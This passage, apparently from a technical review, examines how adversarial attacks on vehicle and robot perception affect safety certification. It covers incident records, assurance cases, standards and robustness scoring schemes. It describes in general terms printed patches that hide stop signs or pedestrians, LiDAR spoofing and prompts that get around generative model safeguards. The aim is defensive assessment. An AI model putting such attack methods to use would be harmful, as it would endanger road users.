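| Both | 46 | 25 | 21 |

Of the 132 incidents that affected only safety, 76 were automotive, and 50 involved Tesla's driver assistance systems. Only nine of the 132 were misuse, and these were not necessarily attacks. In one, a navigation algorithm led to delivery drivers having to take unsafe routes. The security incidents mostly involved generative AI and facial recognition. In one incident that affected both safety and security, hackers took remote control of a Tesla Model S rather than misleading its perception.

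Most of the recorded safety incidents therefore had no known attacker, though some may still have involved one. May and colleagues relied on published reports without verifying each one. If an adversarial pattern caused a crash and nobody noticed it, the report would probably describe a malfunction, and the incident would be listed under misbehaviour.

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, reviewed more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database to identify how AI causes harm, then checked the resulting categories on a random sample of 200. Failures of the AI itself were the most prominent cause. Most of the recorded attacks on AI systems took place in experiments and caused no real-world harm. Some of these experiments showed that an attacker could make a Tesla on Autopilot accelerate and veer into the oncoming lane. In practice, attackers more often used text prompts to get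 around the safeguards of generative models.

Hoffmann warns that the database depends on journalism and so over-represents events that attract attention. A deliberate attack that crashed a car would certainly attract attention, so journalists would probably report it if they heard about it. The scarcity of such reports is therefore slightly stronger evidence that these attacks are rare, but only for attacks that somebody recognised.

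Crash investigations show that serious failures can occur without an attacker. Hoffmann reports that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, identified a problem it calls "automation complacency", in which drivers trust the system too much and stop monitoring it. In many of the accidents NHTSA investigated, the system handed control back to the driver less than one second before impact. The same complacency would make a successful attack more dangerous, because the driver would be slow to correct the car's mistake.

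### What practitioners report

Surveys can uncover incidents that never reach the media. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, questioned 139 people who work with machine learning, and 24 of them (17.3%) reported that their AI systems had been circumvented. Only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Two involved training data and three involved misleading a trained model. Of the other 19 people, nine gave too little detail to classify, six described data breaches, and four described ordinary security problems such as botnets.

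Two of the three reports about misled models concerned autonomous vehicles whose image recognition errors had led to dangerous path planning. The respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors intentionally, so these are not confirmed attacks. They do show that even people in the industry may be unable to tell an attack from a fault.

The survey by Grosse and colleagues is a poor guide to how often vehicles are attacked. They recruited respondents through their own contacts and online communities, and the respondents worked in many fields, most often healthcare and IT security. Only 28.7% said they knew about attacks on machine learning, so some of the others may have missed an attack.

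*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) is a larger survey with similar limits. It covers more than 250 practitioners, but the sample is biased towards Europe, and the paper warns that real threat levels may be higher than its results suggest.

### Why the record is thin

There is little evidence of deliberate attacks on vehicle perception outside research, possibly because attackers have easier options. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or take it down. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) collected 32 AI security incidents and found that many stemmed from a failure to follow good security and privacy practices. The people described earlier who evaded a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages also used simple methods. By contrast, most of the adversarial patterns that Wang and colleagues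 tried on production cars did not work.

If this explanation is correct, an assessor should prioritize ordinary software security and missing, covered or false signs. A car that uses a map to slow down at a junction even when it cannot detect the stop sign could handle both a stolen sign and an adversarial one.

Adversarial patterns would still appeal to an attacker who wanted to affect only automated vehicles. Human drivers would continue to recognise the sign, so they might not report it.

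The other possibility is that attacks happen but go unrecognised or unreported. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations and found that practitioners lacked the tools to detect and respond to attacks on machine learning. An attacker could remove a printed pattern before investigators arrived, or use infrared light, which people cannot see. Companies may also want to keep an incident private. When Bieringer and colleagues asked for feedback on their reporting scheme, some of the feedback was that companies might not want to share the requested information with outsiders.

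If attacks can go unrecognised, a clean record is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a fleet completes a million drives with no confirmed attack. If investigators would recognise every attack, an assessor can be 95% confident that the true attack rate is below about three per million drives. If they would recognise only one attack in a hundred, the limit rises to about 300 per million. If nobody knows what share they would recognise, the assessor cannot set a useful limit.

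An assessor can improve this evidence by asking the manufacturer to save the sensor data recorded before every crash, missed sign or unexplained stop. Investigators could then look for altered objects and false signals. If they checked thousands of failures and found nothing suspicious, that would support the view that attacks which leave a trace in the data are rare.

Attacks could quickly become more common, even if they have been rare so far. Two patterns hid a stop sign from C2 in every run, and anyone with the image file for either pattern could print a copy.

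## What attack results do to a certification argument

How an attack result affects a certificate depends on the claims and assumptions in the argument behind it. The same printed pattern can invalidate one argument and leave another intact.

### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete assurance case for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. SMIRK's radar first checks for an object that the car is on course to hit within four seconds. A camera model then classifies the object as a pedestrian or not. If the model detects a pedestrian, one check compares the image with the training data and another tests for physical impossibilities, such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks.

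The argument starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

| Part of the argument | Content for SMIRK |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The car brakes if, and only if, it is about to hit a pedestrian |
| First sub-claim | The detector identifies pedestrians whenever the radar reports an object less than four seconds away |
| Second sub-claim | The detector rejects false detections that do not resemble the training data |
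| Numerical targets | Miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres; in 99% of five-frame sequences, miss no pedestrian in more than one frame |
| Evidence | Results on images kept out of training, and simulated drives with the whole system |
| Assumptions | A rural single-lane road, clear daylight, clean sensors, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and a top speed of 70 km/h |

Even for this narrow setting, the process that Borg and colleagues followed produces 34 separate items of evidence and documentation.

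*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example from BSI, the UK's standards body, shows where such targets come from. It applies a specification for AI safety in road vehicles to a stop sign detector. It starts with an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and converts it into an acceptable chance of missing any one sign. Given the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance, the target becomes finding stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres. Hawkins combines this target with limits on false detections and position errors into a single requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The detector must meet it in rain, fog, glare and poor light, and when signs are damaged or up to 50% obscured.

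Neither example covers attacks. Borg and colleagues left out security because they followed ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle works as designed but its design is inadequate. They note that the standard explicitly excludes attacks. Hawkins's requirement covers some of the same physical changes an attacker might make, but a sign with 10% of its surface hidden by leaves is a much easier test than one with the same area covered by stickers designed to mislead the detector.

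### How a defeater weakens the argument

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of an assurance case. Engineers often write one as a clause beginning with "unless". *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone that has enough battery charge to complete its flight, unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated. For SMIRK, one could write that the detector identifies pedestrians within 50 metres, unless a pedestrian wears a pattern designed to prevent detection.

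Gohar and colleagues searched 20 years of literature and sorted the defeaters they found into seven categories. Six cover faulty logic, operating conditions, weak evidence, poor requirements, system structure and uncertainty. The seventh covers adversaries, who can undermine the evidence and the claims, including safety claims that do not mention security. The taxonomy draws on only six safety arguments, and its adversarial category has a single subtype, "malicious intent". Reviewers can use it as a reminder to consider attacks, but it gives them little help in finding any.

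A trial might show that a printed shirt hides its wearer from a pedestrian detector. That result would contradict a developer's claim that the detector finds all pedestrians. It would also discredit any earlier report from the developer that such shirts do not fool the detector.

Often, though, an attack leaves the evidence true but shows that it does not support the full claim. The detector still finds 93% of the pedestrians in its test images, but this figure does not support a claim about people who choose their clothes to evade detection. More test images of the same kind will not help, so the developer has to narrow the claim, add a defence or produce a different kind of evidence.

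### What each kind of evidence assumes

Accuracy on held-out images, which are kept out of training, is good evidence of accuracy in service only if the images in service resemble those in the test. In Hawkins's example, people who did not develop the model create the final test set and include difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, but an attacker can still choose an image unlike any in the set.

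A detector can also meet an average target when its failures are concentrated on a few signs. If testers pool the frames from all signs, it could meet the 95% target while missing one sign in 20 throughout the approach, and an attacker can choose which sign. SMIRK's target for five-frame sequences exposes such failures better because it limits how often misses cluster, but it still allows 1% of sequences to fail.

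A record of failure-free operation depends on a similar assumption. Suppose a braking system passes 3,000 pedestrians without missing one. If the chance of a miss on each pass is p, and the passes are independent, the chance of no misses is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

If a system completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, an assessor can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 0.1%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failures would be only 5%. For n failure-free trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is approximately 3/n.

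The 0.1% bound applies only to pedestrians like those in the sample, not to an attacker. Suppose a certain pattern always defeats the detector, and one pedestrian in a million happens to wear something similar. The 3,000 passes would have only a 0.3% chance of including such a person, and the bound would still be correct for ordinary pedestrians, but an attacker could wear the pattern every day. Gohar and colleagues list a related fallacy, the belief that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well. By the same formula, 100 successful flights rule out only failure rates above about 3%, even without an attacker.

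Redundant sensors let a developer claim a much lower failure rate than testing could easily show. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. Confirming that figure directly would take about three million encounters without a joint miss. In general, the chance that both fail is

P(camera misses) × P(radar misses, given that the camera misses).

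Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in one encounter in a million. If the radar instead misses 10% of the pedestrians that the camera misses, the joint rate is one in 10,000, which is 100 times higher. An object designed to fool both sensors could make their failures coincide even more often. If such an object appeared in one encounter in 100,000 and worked half the time, it would add five joint misses per million encounters to the one expected under independence.

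Two sensors do not always provide redundancy. SMIRK brakes only if the radar reports an object and the camera model recognises a pedestrian. If each independently misses one pedestrian in 1,000, the car fails to brake for about two in 1,000. An attacker can prevent braking by fooling either one.

A model's confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. Developers check calibration on sample images, but it can fail under attack because an attacker can cause the model to make errors with high confidence. Conformal prediction has a similar weakness unless the developer enlarges its prediction sets to allow for attacks.

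SMIRK's design suggests another way to exploit a warning. The system discards detections in images that look unlike its training data, because such detections might cause needless braking. A pedestrian in sufficiently strange clothing could therefore trigger the warning and prevent the car from braking, even though the camera model had recognised a person. An assessor should ask both how accurate the warning is and what the vehicle does after it.

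Of these five kinds of evidence, only a mathematical proof can hold against a deliberate attack, and only within its perturbation budget. Hawkins's example uses DeepCert, a method that combines tests with formal verification, to examine the effect of haze. The chosen model keeps its mean average precision above 0.90 until the haze reaches 0.5 on the method's scale. A sticker that fools the model would show that the safety claim also needs evidence about stickers, but it would not contradict the haze result, because the analysis covers only haze.

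### Failure rates and attack feasibility

Safety engineers can estimate from past frequencies how often a lens will get dirty or a wire will break, because these faults do not react to the car's design. They combine these estimates with judgements about the harm. Borg and colleagues, for example, rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but fairly controllable, since the driver can still brake. They rated needless braking as slightly less severe but much harder for the driver to control.

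If a manufacturer fixes one weakness, an attacker can look for another, and a long period without attacks can end as soon as somebody publishes a method. Security engineers therefore usually rate how difficult an attack would be instead of estimating how often it will happen.

ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, includes this approach. In one of its rating methods, the analyst grades an attack's feasibility from very low to high, based on the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment the attacker would need. The analyst then combines this grade with the severity of the harm to get a risk value from 1 to 5.

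The LiDAR attack on a car at 60 km/h required specialists and purpose-built tracking equipment, which suggests a lower grade. Copying a published stop sign pattern requires only a printer and a few minutes beside an unguarded sign, so its grade would be high for any car on which it works. Before the pattern was published, an attacker would have had to design it, so its grade would have been lower. Publication can therefore raise the risk without any change to the car or its failure statistics.

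These grades are also only ranks. They do not measure how much more likely a "high" attack is than a "medium" one, so an analyst cannot multiply them by a failure rate.

### Adding attacks to the total risk

A simple formula shows what is missing when an assessor tries to combine the two approaches. Let q be the share of encounters in which an attack is present, pₙ the failure rate without an attack, and pₐ the failure rate with one. The overall chance of failure per encounter is

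(1 − q)pₙ + q·pₐ,

which is close to pₙ + q·pₐ when attacks are rare. Multiplying each term by the harm it would cause turns the failure rate into a measure of risk.

Ordinary tests can estimate pₙ. A trial with a stated attack can estimate pₐ for that attack, although a better attack might succeed more often. Nobody has a reliable estimate of q for road vehicles, and the incident record cannot provide one as long as investigators may fail to recognise attacks.

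An assessor can still calculate how common attacks would have to be to matter. Attacks cause as many failures as natural conditions when q is approximately pₙ/pₐ. If natural failures happen once in 1,000 encounters and an attack works half the time, one encounter in 500 would have to involve an attack, which seems very unlikely on public roads. If better engineering cuts natural failures to one in a million, one attack in 500,000 encounters is enough. Attacks therefore make up a growing share of the risk as a system becomes safer in ordinary use.

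A fleet average can make this risk look smaller than it is at a particular place. Suppose 10,000 cars with the same software pass an altered stop sign in one day and half miss it. That would be 5,000 failures at one junction, even if attacks made up a tiny share of encounters nationwide. The failures would also share a cause, so one car's failure would suggest that the others could fail the same way.

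The two unknowns are also not independent. An attack that works reliably is more attractive to use, so a higher pₐ could lead to a higher q. A defence that reduces pₐ might then reduce the risk both by making attacks less likely to succeed and by making them less worthwhile.

Operators can limit q in some places. A warehouse operator can control who enters and inspect the signs every morning, but a city cannot do this for every road. An assurance case that relies on attacks being rare should state the expected exposure as an assumption and explain who checks it. Where nobody can check it, reporting pₙ, pₐ and the break-even value of q is more informative than multiplying pₐ by a guessed q.

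### What standards and laws require

The texts that matter most here are ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024); ISO/SAE 21434; the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural network robustness; machine-learning guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA); and Article 15 of the EU's AI Act. None of them sets a minimum robustness score.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it asks for | Type of requirement |
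|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024, due for revision | A project-specific argument that the AI in a vehicle does not create unreasonable risk | Objective, with a process for meeting it |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Published in 2021 | Analysis and treatment of cybersecurity risks in vehicle electronics | Method |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Parts 1 and 2 published, Part 3 in draft | Suitable ways to assess a neural network's robustness | Method |
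| EASA guidance | Issue 02 published, Issue 03 proposed | Verification that a model is stable and robust, including adversarial test cases | Objective, with suggested ways to meet it |
| AI Act, Article 15 | In law, with high-risk duties postponed | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Objective |

ISO/PAS 8800 has no general threshold because, according to its introduction, uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so quickly that ISO considered it impossible to give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk. The 0.90 in Hawkins's example is therefore a target derived for one detector, not a pass mark the specification sets for every car. ISO describes the specification's scope as output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors, without mentioning attackers. A replacement is at an early stage. ISO's *New work items*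 (2026) lists proposals for one part on definitions and another on general requirements, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* (2026) describes a planned series of standards.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series helps a tester choose and apply methods but does not set a required result. Part 1 gives an overview of the available methods (ISO/IEC, 2021). Part 2 covers formal methods, and its introduction distinguishes demonstrating robustness with statistics from proving it (ISO/IEC, 2023). Part 3 will cover statistical methods. The vote on its draft has closed, but ISO has not yet published it.

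EASA's guidance is the most specific about testing. In Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, EASA sets numbered objectives for developers, including verifying that a trained model remains stable under small disturbances, such as sensor noise, and robust in adverse conditions. For robustness, it suggests testing with edge cases, inputs from outside the expected operating conditions, and "adversarial" cases, meaning those that do not come from the requirements but could still disrupt the model. This definition is broader than deliberate attacks. EASA also suggests using optimisation tools to imitate an attacker, and notes that formal methods currently appear limited to "local evaluations".

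EASA repeats the robustness objective for the version of the model that will run on the aircraft's hardware, but does not include adversarial cases in its suggested tests for that version. Converting a model to new hardware can change its behaviour, so the developer should repeat the attacks on the final version. EASA also suggests adding successful adversarial inputs to the training data. Those inputs then no longer provide an independent test, so the assessor needs new ones.

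The aviation rules are still developing. EASA made its first proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025 (EASA, 2026). It told the trade publication Halldale in *Navigating the Runway* that a second proposal will connect these specifications to existing aviation rules. The proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, and comments were due by 12 August 2026.

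Article 15 of the AI Act is the only one of the five that would make resistance to adversarial examples a legal duty. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour, and their developers must take measures "where appropriate" against attacks including adversarial examples. The Act does not define an appropriate level of robustness or specify how strong a test attack should be. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain other EU laws.

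The draft European standard *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282) could eventually add detail on measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. It entered public enquiry in May 2026 and remains unpublished.

Article 15 affects cars and aircraft only indirectly. They have their own approval laws, and the EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes new rules under those laws. EASA wrote its first proposal in response to these requirements. Countries that negotiate vehicle regulations through the United Nations are also discussing AI. In UNECE's *Comments on AI-09-06 (consolidated reference document)* (2026), France supports keeping "adversarial input manipulation" and unreliable uncertainty estimates in a draft list of risks.

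None of these texts sets a threshold, so two developers could follow the same text and test against very different attackers. A compliance statement therefore gives little information about robustness unless it comes with the threat model, the result the developer required, and the reasons for both choices.

### Are adversarial tests too unrealistic for certification?

A manufacturer might object that these tests have little relevance to real driving. In many of them, the attacker knows every parameter of the model and can change individual pixels. Most transferred patterns failed on production cars, and someone who wants to cause an accident can remove a stop sign instead. Testing could continue forever because there is always another attack to try, and defences such as adversarial training can reduce accuracy in ordinary traffic.

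This is a good objection to making a score on altered image files a condition of approval. A manufacturer could raise that score while making the system less safe in everyday use, and the score would still be a poor guide to physical attacks. The objection is much weaker against trials that use printed patterns, projected light or false sensor signals under realistic conditions. Two published methods hid a stop sign from one production car in every run, and the LiDAR attack worked at normal driving speed.

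A test can be useful even if the event it reproduces is uncommon. Engineers routinely test software with extreme values that users rarely enter, because these tests reveal faults that may also appear in other circumstances. Attacks on perception can reveal such faults too. For example, repeated stripes can fool a depth sensor whether they come from an attacker's projector or a farmer's fence.

To keep testing from going on indefinitely, the developer and assessor can agree on the attacker's time, equipment and knowledge before it begins, much as security engineers already do when they rate the feasibility of an attack. For example, they might require that an independent team get four weeks to attack the braking system with printed objects and full knowledge of the model. If the team finds no failure, the developer can claim only that the system withstood that kind of effort in the assurance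 case. An assessor can understand this limited claim, and another team can try to improve on the attack.

A white-box test, which approximates the worst case, fits within such a limit if the assessor separately reports how hard any successful attack would be without access to the model.

### When to reopen the argument

An assurance case describes a particular version of a system at a particular time. ISO/PAS 8800 has clauses on periodically re-evaluating the argument and on reapproving a model after retraining. But an annual review could leave a newly discovered weakness unexamined for most of a year, so certain events should trigger an immediate review.

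| Change | Evidence that may no longer apply | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Update or compression of the model | Attack results, proofs and confidence calibration for the old version | Repeat the proofs and calibration, and design new attacks on the new version |
| New camera, lens or filter | Physical trials and accuracy figures from the old camera | Repeat trials at each distance and light level |
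| New tracking or braking settings | Closed-loop results | Repeat drives with and without attacks |
| New operating area | Test accuracy and assumptions about exposure | Test local conditions and reconsider who can reach the signs and sensors |
| Newly published attack | Feasibility ratings and claims that no practical attack exists | Try the attack on the current system, adapting it if necessary |
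| Unexplained failure in service | Any evidence that should have ruled it out | Check the recorded sensor data for signs of an attack |

After a model update, the old adversarial patterns are useful only as a quick check for weaknesses the update didn't remove, because the new model may resist them and still fail against patterns designed for it.

A new camera can change the result of an attack even if the model stays the same. A stronger infrared filter could block an attack that worked before. A sharper lens could make a fine printed pattern visible from farther away, so the developer cannot assume that better image quality will make every attack harder.

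A manufacturer can easily miss a newly published attack because nothing in the vehicle has changed, so someone there needs to follow the research and decide which results are relevant. An attack that works only on a type of LiDAR the car does not use can wait. If an attack hides pedestrians from a camera model similar to the car's, the manufacturer should test it promptly, even if the published experiment used a different car.

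Good records make this decision faster. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and proposes a standard form for documenting each defeater. The form records who found the defeater and how, which version and component it affects, where it applies, and why it matters. It also covers the limits of any remedy, the remaining risk, and the events that should prompt a new evaluation.

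For the printed shirt, a card might record that the pattern hid its wearer from version 3 of the detector at 10 to 20 metres in daylight. It might add that version 4 detected the wearer of the same shirt, but that nobody had yet designed a pattern for version 4. An assessor reading the card would know that the defeater was still open despite the successful retest. If a new pattern then worked on version 4, the operator might have to lower the vehicle's speed or restrict where it drives until the developer fixed the detector.

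## Putting robustness into a maturity level or trust score

A buyer or regulator often wants a single level or number for the whole machine, but properly describing even one unresolved weakness can take a page. Researchers have proposed several ways to produce such a rating for robots. Depending on the method, a serious robustness failure can lower the rating sharply, slightly or not at all.

### Sandia's grid and its five levels

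*Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI* (Darling, Hesu and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, which made it public in January 2026. The proposal starts from the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023): validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy, and fairness.

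Darling and colleagues pair each of these seven characteristics with six stages in the life of a system: requirements, data collection, training, testing, deployment and monitoring. An assessor can examine each of the 42 combinations, such as privacy at the deployment stage. Each characteristic would also have its own maturity levels, and the proposal gives a "notional" set for robustness.

| Level | Name | Evidence required |
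|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ad-hoc testing | A few scenarios and informal claims |
| 2 | Structured testing | Documented scenarios covering the identified operating conditions |
| 3 | Measurement-driven | Systematic tests, with measurements guiding the choice of scenarios and numerical bounds on performance |
| 4 | Statistical guarantees | Formal guarantees, such as conformal prediction, checked across the operating domain, with monitoring in use |
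| 5 | Formal verification | Proofs about components that combine to guarantee properties of the whole system, with verified responses to violations |

Each measure behind these levels should produce numbers with clear thresholds, lead to specific actions such as alerting an operator, and offer mathematical guarantees where possible. Together, the measures should cover the whole life of the system, because a single measure may suit only some stages. Darling and colleagues use uncertainty estimates as their example. A drone could, for instance, switch to a cautious fallback when its uncertainty passes a threshold.

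Their case study is a system that detects drones near restricted airspace. A missed drone is a security threat, but operators learn to ignore the warnings if false alarms are frequent. Real test flights for every combination of drone, terrain, light and weather would cost too much, so the team generates synthetic images. The team measures the detector's uncertainty, mostly with ensembles of models, generates more images like the ones that caused high uncertainty, then retrains the detector and measures again. The image generator can also modify a drone's appearance as an attacker might.

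Darling and colleagues report a preliminary finding that the detector is less likely to be right when its uncertainty is high, but they give no error rates and no results under attack. The relationship might not hold under attack, since Galil and El-Yaniv made a classifier more confident when it was wrong without changing any of the labels it predicted. An assessor who bases a robustness level on uncertainty should therefore also ask for tests that attack the uncertainty estimate.

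Darling and colleagues leave open how much uncertainty should trigger a fallback, how much synthetic testing is enough, and how to turn a finding such as "high uncertainty in forested terrain at dusk" into a maturity level. They also ask how to make levels comparable across characteristics. Until levels are comparable, averaging a level 4 for privacy with a level 2 for robustness has no clear meaning.

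### When a proof outranks a more relevant test

Sandia's ladder ranks methods of gathering evidence. Suppose the developer of robot A proves, for a set of test images, that changing each pixel by up to 2/255 cannot make its detector miss a person. The developer of robot B has no proof but has driven the robot towards people wearing printed patterns, at several distances and under different lighting. An attacker can wear a patterned shirt more easily than edit the camera's data, so robot B's evidence concerns the more likely attack. Yet an assessor who went by the names of the levels would put robot A at level 5 and robot B at level 2.

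Robot A does not qualify for level 5, because that level requires proofs that combine to guarantee a property of the whole system, and robot A's proof covers only one component. If the levels are cumulative, as they are in many maturity models, robot A would also need documented tests across its operating conditions to get past level 1.

This reply corrects a misreading of the ladder, but it also puts level 5 out of reach for most robots. Nobody can yet formally describe every pattern a person might wear, so nobody can prove that a camera-based robot will stop for a person wearing any of them. Cost is another obstacle. Vassilev and colleagues note that fields such as avionics use formal methods mainly where regulations require them. If no robot reaches level 5, assessors may feel pressure to award it for the small proofs developers can produce, which would bring back the original problem.

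The definitions also do not mention an attacker. A robot could reach level 4 with an ordinary conformal guarantee, which assumes that new images resemble the calibration images. An attacker can break that assumption. One fix is to attach a threat model to every level. Robot A would then have a proof for pixel changes up to 2/255, and robot B would have structured tests for printed patterns. Neither would outrank the other, and a buyer worried about printed patterns would know that robot B had the relevant evidence.

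### Well tested does not mean robust

A maturity level can describe how well a system performs or how well its developer has measured that performance. In *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model*, Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025) state explicitly that their levels describe how well performance has been measured. They score an AI system from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions: performance characterisation, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. They do not combine the scores into a total, and a system must meet all of a level's criteria to reach it.

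One example is PhaseNet, a model that picks out earthquake signals. It reached level 3 for performance because its developers had measured its accuracy and uncertainty on the right data. It stayed at level 1 for bias and robustness. They had identified and measured some sources of bias, but had not measured robustness.

By the same logic, a detector that fails under most attacks could reach a high robustness level if its developer had tested it thoroughly and reported the failures. The reported failures would help a buyer decide where not to use the detector, but the level would mislead anyone who took it as a sign that the detector resists attacks. An assessor should therefore report how thorough the testing was separately from its results.

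### The T0–T5 scale

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a July 2026 survey from the research group SparkLab and several universities, grades the claim a developer can justify about a robot.

| Level | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| T0 | No claim about deployment, however impressive the demonstrations |
| T1 | Narrow, largely predefined behaviour within independent physical limits, under continuous human supervision |
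| T2 | Selected skills, with monitoring and timely human help |
| T3 | A complete task within a validated boundary, including knowing when to stop or ask for help |
| T4 | Several tasks, with foreseeable failures handled without immediate human help |
| T5 | A claim that stays justified as tasks, models and conditions change |

The assessor considers five dimensions: capability, safety and remaining risk, system assurance (including hardware protection and fallback), evidence, and governance during use. The overall level cannot be higher than the lowest level supported for any safety-critical dimension. If a warehouse robot's safety evidence supports only T2, the robot is at T2, even if everything else about it supports T4.

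A level applies to one configuration, task and setting, so the same robot can have several levels. A simple industrial machine in a tightly controlled area could reach T4 while a robot with a far more general model stays at T1. A robot loses its level if its evidence expires, its monitoring fails or an incident remains unresolved.

The safe-success rate, which the survey proposes, suits this kind of scale. It is the share of trials in which the robot completes the task without an unacceptable violation. If a robot completes 90 of 100 deliveries but passes dangerously close to a person in 15 of those 90, its completion rate is 90% and its safe-success rate is 75%. An attack that hides people from the robot could lower the safe-success rate without changing the completion rate.

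The scale has no numerical thresholds, which the survey leaves to standards for each field. The level definitions also do not mention attacks, although the survey recommends testing with visual patches, false sensor signals and deceptive content. Two assessors could therefore disagree about whether T3 requires a robot to withstand an adaptive attack. The list of dimensions puts robustness under capability, alongside quality and efficiency, so a developer could argue that a robustness failure is not safety-critical and does not limit the level. A standard based on the scale would need to rule out that argument.

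### A security score for humanoid robots

*SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) calculates a percentage instead of a level. It collects 39 attacks and 35 defences from 89 studies. The attacks range from firmware tampering to hidden voice commands. Each attack i has a severity wᵢ, which is its likelihood times its impact, both scored from 0 to 1. Attacks that cannot apply to a particular robot get wᵢ = 0.

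Each defence j then gets two ratings. One, cᵢⱼ, is how well it can stop attack i, in steps of 25% from no effect to complete protection. The other, mⱼ, is how fully the robot implements it. The combined protection against attack i is

Cᵢ = 1 − (1 − cᵢ₁m₁) × (1 − cᵢ₂m₂) × … × (1 − cᵢ₃₅m₃₅),

and the robot's score is the average protection, weighted by severity:

100 × Σ wᵢCᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The humanoid Digit scored 79.5%, the G1 EDU 48.9% and Pepper 39.9%. Surve and colleagues repeated the calculation 1,000 times, varying the inputs by up to 25%, which gave ranges of about 3 to 4 points on either side of each score. They worked from public datasheets, official documents and a standard deployment scenario, so the scores reflect documented defences, not the results of attacks on the robots.

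The formula for Cᵢ assumes that the defences work independently. Under that assumption, eight fully implemented defences that each stop 25% of attempts would together count as 90% protection. An adaptive attacker, however, designs one attack to get past all of them at once. Varying the ratings by 25% does not test the assumption of independence.

Any one weakness also has little effect on the total. If all 39 attacks applied and were equally severe, losing all protection against printed patches would lower the score by at most 2.6 points, which is less than the 3.2-point margin on Digit's score.

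Surve and colleagues warn against using the totals to rank robots with very different abilities, because a less capable robot may score higher simply by lacking a vulnerable component. They consider the method most useful for diagnosis, and they also score the defences in each of seven layers of the robot, from its hardware to its interaction with people. An engineer can learn more about where to work from those seven scores than from the percentage.

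### Counting adversarial robustness twice, or not at all

A score built on NIST's characteristics has no obvious place for adversarial robustness. NIST discusses robustness under "valid and reliable", where it means maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances, but lists adversarial examples as a common concern under "secure and resilient". Vassilev and colleagues, also writing for NIST, describe work on such attacks as "neither a complete solution to, nor a subset of" any one characteristic.

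An assessor could reasonably enter the same attack result under both validity and security. Suppose a system scores 90 on all seven characteristics before anyone considers attacks, and would score 20 on an attack test. The average falls to 80 if the 20 replaces only the security score, and to 70 if it also replaces the validity score. If the validity and security teams each expect the other to run the test, and neither does, the average stays at 90.

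Existing schemes already overlap in this way. Steinmetz and colleagues include adversarial manipulation under robustness and adversarial examples under security. Surve and colleagues list printed patches as an attack on sensing and adversarial cues as an attack on social interaction, citing the same study of patches that hide people from a detector for both. Three of the eight characteristics in DecodingTrust, a set of tests for language models, concern robustness, so a plain average gives robustness three-eighths of the weight by default.

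Some overlap between validity and security is legitimate because robustness is relevant to both. The assessor can separate them by recording natural robustness, such as a detector's performance in fog, under validity and adversarial robustness, such as its performance against a designed pattern, under security. If one result bears on both, only one score should change, and a cross-reference is enough for the other.

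Taking the lowest score instead of the average makes double counting harmless, since the lowest score in the example is 20 whether the result appears once or twice. But the only protection against a missing test is to require the assessor to fill in an entry for adversarial robustness, if necessary with "not tested".

The headings may also change, because NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), which contains the seven characteristics, is under revision. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A score that uses the framework should therefore state which version it follows.

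### Ways of combining the scores

Suppose an assessor gives system A 95 for validity, 90 for safety, 85 for transparency and 20 for robustness, and gives system B 70 for each. The table shows the results of combining each system's scores under several rules. In the weighted means, the other three characteristics share the remaining weight equally.

| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 72.5 | 70 |
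| Weighted mean, robustness 10% | 83 | 70 |
| Weighted mean, robustness 50% | 55 | 70 |
| Geometric mean | 62 | 70 |
| Minimum | 20 | 70 |
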